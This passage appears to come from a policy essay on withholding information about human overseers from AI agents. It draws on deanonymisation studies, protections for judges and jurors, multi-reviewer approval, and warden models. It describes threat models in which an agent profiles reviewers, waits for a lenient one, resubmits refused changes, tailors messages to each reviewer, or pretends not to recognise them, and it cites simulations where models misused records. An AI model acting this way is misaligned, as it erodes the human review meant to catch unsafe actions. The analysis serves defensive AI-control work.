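People may miss a model's memory less than developers expect. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated the model without memory about as useful and competent as the one that remembered them. In an exploratory comparison, people whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, which would be worrying in an overseer if the difference isn't due to chance. The conversations were about relationships, though, and an engineer who had to explain the same codebase every morning would probably notice the loss more. The agent could still keep notes on the code but not on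 the engineer.

Deleting old conversations may not remove what an agent has retained about its overseers. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites research showing that querying agents can reveal private information in their memory, and other research on how the skills agents learn can retain sensitive details from earlier interactions. A company would also have to delete the notes and skills the agent derived from the conversations, and avoid training later models on one reviewer's approvals, since a model can learn her habits from rewards without any record of her.

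### Work files, messages and past verdicts

An employer can use ordinary permissions to block an agent's access to an overseer's messages and past verdicts, without retraining the model. These sources contain some of the most dangerous information. Messages reveal what she is working on, whom she trusts and occasionally something she badly wants to hide. Her past verdicts are probably the best basis for predicting her next one.

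Some information about overseers reaches a model without anyone deciding to share it. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quote the account owner's email address when asked who had written one of the owner's texts. They then ran nearly all their tests through a plain connection to the models, to keep account details out. A company that hides reviewers' names would have to check what its own software adds to the model's input.

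How much the company loses by withholding information depends on the agent's job. An agent that arranges meetings is useless without a calendar, while one that fixes software bugs rarely needs anybody's mail. Reviewers' past verdicts are harder to withhold, because agents can learn from them which mistakes to avoid. The company can keep most of that benefit by turning the verdicts into written rules. An agent can learn as much from the rule "Every change to the login system needs a test" as from ten refusals by one reviewer, without learning anything about her in particular. Written rules may also make reviewers' standards more alike, which makes a profile less useful. Outside evaluators who publish their verdicts can't withhold them this way.

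### Why removing names is not enough

Companies often try to protect people by deleting names from text before a model sees it. This was already inadequate when Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary writing, and that the text-anonymisation tools of the time did not prevent it. They also warned about chatbots that draw out personal information through harmless-looking questions, which an agent that talks to its overseer every day has many chances to ask.

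Since then, researchers have moved from guessing traits to naming people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested re-identification on users of Hacker News, a technology forum. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, using AI agents instead of a specially designed algorithm. The main tests varied widely in their conditions.

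| Study | What the model received | Possible people | Web search | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Edited profiles of 338 forum users | Anyone | Yes | 67% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 987 LinkedIn profiles to match with forum accounts | About 89,000 | No | 45% |
| Wen and Li | 822 generated interviews | Anyone | Yes | 47–48% (best models) |
| Ko and colleagues | Two film ratings with approximate dates | 1,000 | No | 79% (GPT-5) |
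| Desai and colleagues | One anonymous peer review | Anyone | No | 55% |
| Desai and colleagues | One anonymous peer review and a list of reviewers | 3,672 | No | 76% |

The forum users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The people behind the generated interviews had also introduced themselves on Reddit. On the other hand, the methods produced few false matches. In the LinkedIn test, 99% of the proposed matches at that setting were correct.

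An overseer belongs to a much smaller group than any of these people. A company may have a handful of evaluators, and an agent may know all their names. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2's success rate rose from 55% to 76% when it was given the list of reviewers. The list included the reviewer for only 84% of those reviews, so the model identified about nine in ten of the people it could have identified. Choosing among six people instead of thousands should be easier still, although colleagues who work on the same problems may write alike.

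How well a model can recognise someone depends largely on how much of her writing it has seen. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer. It named none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated as most familiar. In a separate set of reviews contributed by six people, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the two most senior reviewers 66% of the time and the other four 23% of the time. Length also seems to matter, so a junior employee who writes only "approved" gives a model almost nothing to identify her by. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68% of the full reviews in that set but only 31% of the much shorter summary reviews, which all came from two people.

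Fable 5.2's reported confidence also indicates when its guess is likely to be right. On recent public texts, its guesses were right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. It could therefore write a generic message whenever it was unsure who the reviewer was.

In most of these tests the researchers asked the model to identify someone, which users would not usually ask of an agent at work. Ko and colleagues tested whether agents identify people without being asked. They gave agents two tables, one of them anonymous, that had one person in common, and asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7%, 5% and 0%, but also lowered the agents' scores on the task itself by 5 to 10 percentage points.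 When a user asked Claude 4.5 to find a particular person's records, the privacy instruction lowered its task score from 99% to 45%. These are older models, and each table had only ten rows, but the results show that a model can work out who someone is without being told to.

Rewriting a text protects people better than deleting names. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of the privately contributed reviews, two models' success at naming the authors fell from about 41% to 15%. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had identified. Standard removal of names left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the model. Their own method, which replaces revealing details with vaguer ones, left between 0 and 7 identifiable and kept 72–76% of the information that an analyst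 would want.

A loss of about a quarter may be acceptable in a set of interviews, but it would be a serious problem in a code reviewer's comments if the vaguer version no longer showed which line was unsafe.

A model that can recognise a reviewer can't necessarily predict her judgements. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users from their usernames alone. Among users it both knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of its two imitations to the right person 45% of the time. Models therefore retain something about how certain people write, which could help with impersonation. Nobody has shown that they retain enough to forecast how those people would judge a safety test. A reviewer's name is dangerous mainly because an agent can use it to find other records about her, and it is much less useful if the agent can't read those records.

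### The argument for limiting access

The case for withholding information about overseers has four premises.

1. Some information about an overseer helps a model to predict, persuade, deceive or threaten her.
2. A model might use that information to weaken oversight, and the company might not notice.
3. The company can keep a useful share of the information from the model.
4. Doing so costs less than the harm it prevents.

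Demographics and hobbies seem to add little to a predictive profile of an overseer, while a current project, a trusted colleague, a record of similar decisions or a damaging secret could add a lot. A sensible policy would therefore start by withholding a short list of dangerous records rather than trying to hide everything.

The evidence that models would misuse such records is weaker and comes mostly from simulations that left the model few alternatives. Newer models behave much better in these simulations. But companies have to set permissions before anything goes wrong, and a company that waits for clear proof may by then have given its agents years of messages. The weak evidence justifies limits more easily when they impose little burden.

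Imperfect limits on what a model can learn about its overseers can still be useful. In the earlier example of the lenient and strict overseers, cutting the profile's accuracy from 80% to 60% removes about four-fifths of its value. Partial limits help less with secrets, because one damaging email is enough for a threat, so hiding half of someone's mail might only halve the risk.

Most of the dispute is about whether withholding information is worth the trouble. Critics can point out that many overseers are public figures, so there is nothing left to hide. Fame does weaken the case for hiding an overseer's name, but it weakens the case for protecting her private messages much less. Concealing the name of a chief executive with hundreds of interviews online would be pointless. However, those interviews don't contain her private messages or her comments on last month's release, and in the Braunschweig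 phishing experiment, public information was of little use against people with long profiles.

Some agents need access to work email to be useful, which makes it difficult to withhold information about their overseers. This is hardest when one agent both manages an executive's inbox and asks her to approve its own actions. The company can give these jobs to separate agents with separate memories. Even if both run on the same underlying model, neither can read what the other has read unless a file or message connects them. The executive loses the convenience of having a single assistant for both jobs.

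Hiding reviewers' identities could also weaken accountability. If nobody knows who approved a dangerous action, nobody has to answer for it, and reviewers may become careless. But the company can hide names from the model without hiding them from people, by recording who made each decision in a log that managers and auditors can read and agents can't. Courts and journals have long had to balance anonymity and accountability in similar ways.

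An honest model can also explain things better if it knows its reader. A statistician and a lawyer need different accounts of the same test. The company could tell the model what expertise the reader has without saying who she is, but in a team of six, "the statistician" may be enough to identify her. Letting every reviewer choose between a few standard versions, such as a technical summary and a plain one, and ask questions about whatever is missing would be safer. Her first explanation would be slightly worse, but the model wouldn't have fitted it to her in particular.

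A harder objection to answer is that secrecy can fail without the company noticing. A company may believe its agent doesn't know who the reviewer is, relax its other checks, and never learn that the agent recognised her from her comments. The company can test for this by asking the model to guess the reviewer from the material it normally gets. Desai and colleagues found that a model's stated familiarity with people is a good predictor of whether it can recognise their writing, so even asking the model which names on a list it knows would roughly indicate which reviewers it might recognise. But a model could pretend not to know, and the runs in which models withheld names they had already retrieved show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it has seen. Search and file logs are better evidence, though they can't show what a model remembers from training. The safest policy is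 to keep every other safeguard in place even when the reviewer's identity is secret.

### Which limits are worth having

No one has measured how any of these limits affects real overseers' decisions, so the following ranking, from most to least worthwhile, is a judgment based on indirect evidence.

| Limit | Who must act | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal mail or private messages for agents that request approvals | Employer | High: removes most secrets and current context | Low for coding agents, high for personal assistants |
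| Written rules in place of individual past verdicts | Employer | High where agents make many similar requests | Moderate: someone has to write and update the rules |
| Separate memory for each project, with no notes on people | Employer or agent's developer | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| A role in place of the reviewer's name | Employer | Moderate for little-known reviewers, low for famous ones | Low |
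| No web searches for overseers | Employer | Low to moderate | Low |
| Personal details filtered from training text | Model developer | Uncertain, and low if other routes stay open | Moderate |
| Unlearning of facts about particular people | Model developer | Low, because the facts can return | Moderate |
| All writing by overseers removed from training text | Model developer | Uncertain | High: removes much research on AI safety |

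The limits near the top concern data that the employer already controls and can restrict again if someone makes a mistake. Those near the bottom require a developer to anticipate which overseers will matter, and a company that rents its model can't impose them. The order would change for a prominent outside evaluator, because most of the useful information about her is public. Permissions would protect her less, and filtering would matter relatively more.

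### A coding agent that sees only a role

Suppose a company's coding agent submits software changes all day, and four security reviewers share the work of approving them. The agent sees each reviewer only as "security reviewer". It can read the code, its task, the test results, the company's written security rules and any comments on the current change. It has no access to mail, chat, calendars or earlier verdicts. A separate log records who approved what.

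Suppose also that one reviewer approves a certain kind of unsafe change 30% of the time and the other three each approve it 10% of the time. An agent that knew who was on duty could wait for the lenient reviewer and succeed 30% of the time. If the agent sees only the reviewer's role and the company assigns reviewers at random, it can't choose between them and succeeds 15% of the time, even though the reviewers are no more careful than before.

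A software project's history usually records who approved each change and what they said, so a company that wants to hide its reviewers' identities from a coding agent would have to give the agent a copy without those names and comments. The coding tool would also have to leave out account details. Reviewers shouldn't have fixed shifts, because if a lenient reviewer always works on Fridays, the agent could learn to wait for Friday without knowing anything else about her. New comments should be short and about the code, which also makes it harder to recognise who wrote them. Rewriting comments to disguise the reviewer probably isn't worth the risk of losing a technical detail.

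Withholding information about overseers would cost the agent some useful knowledge. It couldn't remember that one reviewer likes small changes, so it might submit a large one and waste her afternoon. The company could make small changes a rule if they are better for everyone, but if they are only her preference, she would have to ask for them each time. The agent also couldn't take a question directly to the person who understood an old decision. It would have to address the question to a role and let a human forward it.

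To check whether the arrangement works, the company could ask the agent to name the reviewer after each exchange. With four equally likely reviewers, guessing would be right 25% of the time. If the agent were right 60% of the time, some of the information it receives would still be identifying the reviewers, and the company could remove one source after another until the rate fell. A rate of 25% would suggest that the arrangement works but wouldn't prove it, since the agent might be deliberately giving wrong answers.

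Hiding the reviewer's name would also do little to stop an agent that keeps trying. With five independent attempts at the same unsafe change, the agent would succeed at least once 56% of the time without knowing the reviewers, and 83% of the time if it could always pick the lenient one. Sending every resubmission back to the reviewer who refused it would help more than anonymity, and the company could do that without telling the agent who she is.

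## How courts, journals and workplaces protect decision-makers

Courts, journals and companies have long had to deal with people who study a decision-maker to influence her. Some hide her identity or restrict how others may use information about her. Others accept that people know who she is and make her decision harder to sway, for example by requiring a colleague to agree. AI systems weaken the first approach more than the second, because they can often identify an anonymous person from her writing.

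### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning expert, published an analysis of French asylum rulings showing that some judges rejected almost all requests and others very few. The courts had assigned cases at random, so differences between the cases were unlikely to explain the gap, according to Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019). Benesty also created a website where the public could compare judges.

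An official inquiry then considered what to do about published rulings. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, a witness to that inquiry, recalls that the inquiry's main worry was analysis of individual judges, which could allow targeting, personalised campaigns and forum shopping (steering a case to a favourable court). An AI agent that times its requests to reach the most lenient employee does much the same as a forum shopper.

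Members of parliament Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) proposed the ban in *Amendement n° 1425*. Courts could go on publishing judges' names, but nobody could reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent rankings that show one judge to be harsher than another, or more inclined to side with women. The ban became law in March 2019, and a later document from the Assemblée nationale confirms that breaking it is a criminal offence.

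Verfassungsblog argues that the ban is far too broad. It covers academic research as well as commercial prediction, and perhaps even ordinary legal commentary that links a doctrine to a particular judge. It also makes bias harder to expose. French judges had argued that statistics naming individual judges push them towards the average outcome. Both arguments apply to people who evaluate AI systems. Publishing each evaluator's approval rate could reveal that one approves nearly everything, but it could also put pressure on the only one willing to block a release. As with reviewers' names, a company can show the rates to managers and auditors but not to the model.

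The ban was also easy to get around. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* reports that the head of a French analytics company expected to analyse courts instead of individual judges. If a court has only a few judges, its record reveals a good deal about each of them, and the same is true of a team of six evaluators. A judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), complained that publishing names still put insidious pressure on judges, and that people could build statistical models despite the offence.

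In 2026 a government bill proposed removing the names of judges and clerks from published rulings altogether. According to an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale, the aim was to prevent anyone from profiling court staff with generative AI. Members voted in June to delete the provision. Houlié (2026) objected in *Amendement n° 6* that removing names would make rulings harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) appealed in *Amendement n° 26* to the public interest in open rulings. A joint committee of both chambers took up the bill on July 8 (Sénat, 2026).

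A ban on using information works best when people fear the penalty and others can see violations. A website that ranks judges is easy to find, but a model can forecast a reviewer's decision while drafting a summary and never publish the forecast. A similar rule for AI would therefore have to apply to the company running the model, which can be fined and can show an inspector which records its agents can read.

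### Judges' home addresses

The United States restricts a different kind of information, the personal details of federal judges. In July 2020, a former litigant posing as a deliveryman went to the home of federal judge Esther Salas, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband. He had found her personal information online, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

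The act lets federal judges have personal information removed from government websites and limits its resale by data brokers. ProPublica's *S.2340* (2021), a summary of an earlier version, gives home addresses as an example of the information covered and says that judges could also request removal in writing. Judges' rulings remain public, and anyone may still analyse or try to predict them.

This division would suit outside evaluators of AI systems fairly well, because they need to publish their verdicts, but readers can check their reasoning without knowing their home addresses. It would do little to stop a model from using those verdicts to predict the evaluators' behavior, but it would remove some of the information a model could use to threaten them.

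Critics disagreed about whether the act went too far or not far enough. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that the bill would obstruct reporting that holds judges to account, because a judge could demand that most people and businesses stop sharing her information online. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the bill as then written would exempt almost all data brokers. Bloomberg Law's *Left-Out Judges Eye Protections Two Years After New Security Law* (2024) reports that the act left out immigration and Social Security judges, among others. A company could easily make the same mistake by protecting its safety board but not the hundreds of employees who approve agents' requests.

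### Anonymous jurors and reviewers

American courts sometimes withhold jurors' names, even from the parties, when someone might threaten or bribe the jurors. Anonymity may also affect the verdict. In a 1998 experiment by Hazelwood and Brigham, anonymous student juries convicted more often than named ones when the evidence was strong. Anonymity may have freed the students to follow the evidence, or it may have made them feel less accountable for punishing someone.

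Scientific journals usually hide reviewers' names from authors. When van Rooyen and co-authors tested this at the *British Medical Journal* in 1999, asking reviewers to reveal their names made no important difference to the quality of their reviews or their recommendations, but it made people more likely to decline to review. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI models, so anonymity might be worth having just to keep them willing to do it.

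People are fairly bad at identifying anonymous writers. Le Goues and co-authors (2018) asked reviewers at three computer-science conferences to guess who had written the anonymous papers they were judging, and 74–90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Language models do much better. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of anonymous conference reviews, even though a review gives fewer clues than a full paper. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since the human reviewers didn't have to guess, but a journal's experience with human authors is no longer a good guide to how easily a model could identify its reviewers.

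### Making the decision harder to sway

If a model is likely to learn who the reviewer is, the company can try to make that knowledge less useful by giving reviewers written criteria, which reduce the differences between them. In the earlier example of the lenient and strict overseers, a profile was much less useful when their thresholds were close together.

A company should set its criteria for approving a model before anyone sees the test results. It might decide, for example, to block any model that disables its own monitoring in more than 1 run out of 1,000. A model that does so in 4 is then blocked, however mildly its summary describes the failures. The reviewer still has to judge whether each run counts, and a model with a profile of her could try to influence that judgment, so a second person should check any run she excludes. Written criteria also reveal to the model exactly which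 test it has to pass, so the company may want to keep some of the test cases secret.

**Rotation** limits how long one person deals with the same client. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a public company must step aside after five years. This rule is meant to stop auditors from becoming too close to their clients, and it also makes what the client has learned about the partner less useful. However, the new partner knows less about the business.

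Rotating reviewers every five years would be far too slow for an agent that sends one reviewer forty requests a day, because it could learn her habits within weeks. Assigning each request to a random reviewer, as in the earlier coding agent example, works better. But a company with only one biosecurity expert has nobody else to assign to requests that need that expertise.

**A second channel** protects against false claims about who is asking or why. Many companies require staff who receive new bank details by email to phone the supplier on a number they already have. The call helps even if the email is convincing, because the person who wrote it doesn't control the phone line. A reviewer whose agent says that a trusted colleague has approved something should ask the colleague, and a reviewer told that twelve runs failed because a server crashed should check the server's log. These checks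 help only if the agent can't write to the log or answer messages on the colleague's behalf.

People skip such checks when they are busy, so it helps to have software do them. The San Diego phishing researchers recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website, according to HR Dive. Such a password manager won't fill in a password on a fake site, even if the site has fooled the user. Software that compares an agent's request with the permissions its task needs would protect a reviewer in the same way.

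### Requiring several people to agree

Suppose tailoring a message gives a model a 10% chance of swaying any one reviewer into a wrongful approval. If two reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, the model sways both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they share exactly the same weakness, any message that sways one also sways the other, so requiring a second reviewer leaves the chance at 10%.

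| Who must approve | Swayed, if mistakes are independent | Swayed, if all share one weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 10% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 10% |

Real reviewers' mistakes are partly correlated. If the correlation between two reviewers' mistakes were 0.3, the model would sway both 3.7% of the time, nearly four times as often as if their mistakes were independent. Colleagues who trained together and read the same summary probably share some weaknesses. A company gains more from a second reviewer with a different background than from a third who thinks like the other two.

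The two reviewers should each record a decision before seeing the other's, because a reviewer who knows that her colleague has approved may simply go along. At least one of them should also look at the raw results, because two people who believe the same false summary will make the same mistake even if they decide independently.

A profile could undo some of the benefit of having different reviewers. Suppose one reviewer cares mostly about cyberattacks and another about biological weapons. A model that writes to each separately can play down cyberattacks to one and biological weapons to the other. If both must read the same document, playing down either risk may alert the reviewer who cares about it. Companies should therefore keep agents from sending private explanations to individual reviewers, at least for important decisions.

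A company can require everyone's approval to release a system but let any one person halt it. Suppose six people each see a serious problem, and the model has a 50% chance of talking each of them out of acting. The model prevents a halt only if it persuades all six, which happens 1.6% of the time if they decide independently.

This makes false alarms more common. If each of the six would wrongly halt a safe system in 2% of weeks, at least one would do so in about 11% of weeks. That rate is tolerable when a halt means a day's delay, but it would be a serious problem for a system that runs a hospital's records. A company could let one person order a short pause and require a second person to extend it.

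### Training people to resist

Phishing training, which many companies rely on, did very little in the largest controlled test. In the San Diego experiment, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the hospital system's 19,789 employees into five groups. Employees in four groups who clicked on a test email saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while those in the fifth saw only an error message. Over eight months, the trained groups' click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The most successful email, about vacation policy, drew clicks from 31% of the untrained group and 30–32% of the trained groups.

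Only the recipients who clicked, typically about 10%, received any training, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a voluntary exercise may already be more careful. The compulsory annual course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

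A reminder may work as well as training. Ho and colleagues cite a later experiment by Lain and co-authors in which employees who got training did no better than those who got only an email about the consequences of failing again.

Warnings have worked better against persuasion by chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% interval, 37% to 60%), an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

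The warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. The model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Some of the change in answers would therefore have happened without persuasion, and the warning wouldn't have affected it.

Two points is also several times the 0.43 points that personal information added in the *Science* experiments, although the topics and models differed. A simple warning could plausibly offset more influence than a basic profile adds. Telling people which way the model would argue made no further difference.

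Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI. But every participant talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would also have made people ignore good advice. Professional evaluators presumably already know that a model may be one-sided, so a warning might help them less than it helps the public. It might be more useful to employees who approve requests all day and have stopped thinking about that risk, though they may stop noticing a warning that appears every time.

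In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson in which people played a language model going through training. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular reason, or recommended hotels. The chatbots had instructions to personalise their replies using the participants' demographics.

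The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For someone with a 50% chance of giving in, the chance would fall to about 37%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 49%. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the honest request for a donation, so the lesson may have made people more resistant to requests in general. But among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they only hint that the lesson improved people's judgment.

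### A second model that advises the reviewer

The largest measured protection comes from a second AI model, called a warden, that reads the conversation and privately warns the person about manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI adviser, which had a hidden goal in half the cases. The manipulative adviser achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden could only give advice, and it was a weaker model than the adviser.

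One of the four tasks resembled a real approval. A coding agent helped the participant set up a website while trying to get permission to read and change everything in their home folder. The warden reduced the agent's success by 39 points in this task, 45 in choosing an investment, and 38 in choosing a business strategy, but only 19 in choosing between job candidates, a reduction that chance could explain.

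The warden also raised false alarms, and honest advisers' success fell by 8.6 percentage points. This matters a great deal if most requests are honest. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were manipulative and the same rates applied, the warden would prevent between three and four wrongful approvals, but about 85 honest requests would lose approval. That would be a good trade for access to a model's weights but a very bad one for routine edits to a website. The harm to honest requests may be smaller than it sounds, because people whom the warden made wary of an honest coding agent usually offered it narrower access instead of refusing.

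Wachowiak and colleagues also gave the manipulative adviser some participants' personality scores and their answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This made no detectable difference overall, but the estimated effect ranged from 20 points more success in one task to 19 points less in another, so there were too few participants to rule out a sizeable effect.

In simulations where language models also played the people, the manipulative models succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as themselves. A company might therefore be able to protect its reviewers with a small, cheap model. But the simulated people were often poor stand-ins for real ones. Instructing the simulated people to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

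A warden may work in one conversation but fail later, because an agent that deals with it every day could learn which phrases trigger it. A warden built on the same model as the agent might also miss the same things the agent does. And the warden reads everything the reviewer writes, so it could build a profile of her as well. The company can reduce this risk by deleting the warden's memory after each decision.

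### Thousands of requests and hand-picked evaluators

Courts and journals can tolerate a small rate of error because a juror usually hears one case and a journal reviewer may never see the same author again. An agent, however, may send one employee thousands of requests. In a phishing study in San Diego, 9.7% of employees had clicked a link after the first month's email, and 56% had clicked at least one by the eighth month. If two independent reviewers together wrongly approve 1% of an agent's unsafe requests, an agent that makes 1,000 of them will get about 10 through.

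Repeated requests also give the company more chances to notice what an agent is doing. A lawyer who submitted the same rejected claim 100 times would soon be in trouble, and a company can similarly limit how often its agents retry a refused request. To do this, it would need to record refused and suspicious requests as well as successful ones. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports that an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks led to a similar recommendation, to measure how often people report attacks and leak passwords as well as how often they click.

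Courts also try to stop the parties from choosing their judge, whereas AI laboratories choose their own outside evaluators. A laboratory that wanted an easy verdict could hire a lenient evaluator without a model having to persuade anyone. If the laboratory asked its own model to suggest evaluators, the model could use its profiles to decide whom to suggest, before any of the review's protections applied.

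Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how evaluators are chosen matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and co-authors (2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment, the researchers had auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

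An independent body could assign AI evaluators in the same way. This would be difficult mainly because very few organisations can do the work, and a laboratory has good reason to vet anyone who will see its unreleased models. The laboratory could keep the right to reject an evaluator for a stated security reason but give up the right to pick the replacement.
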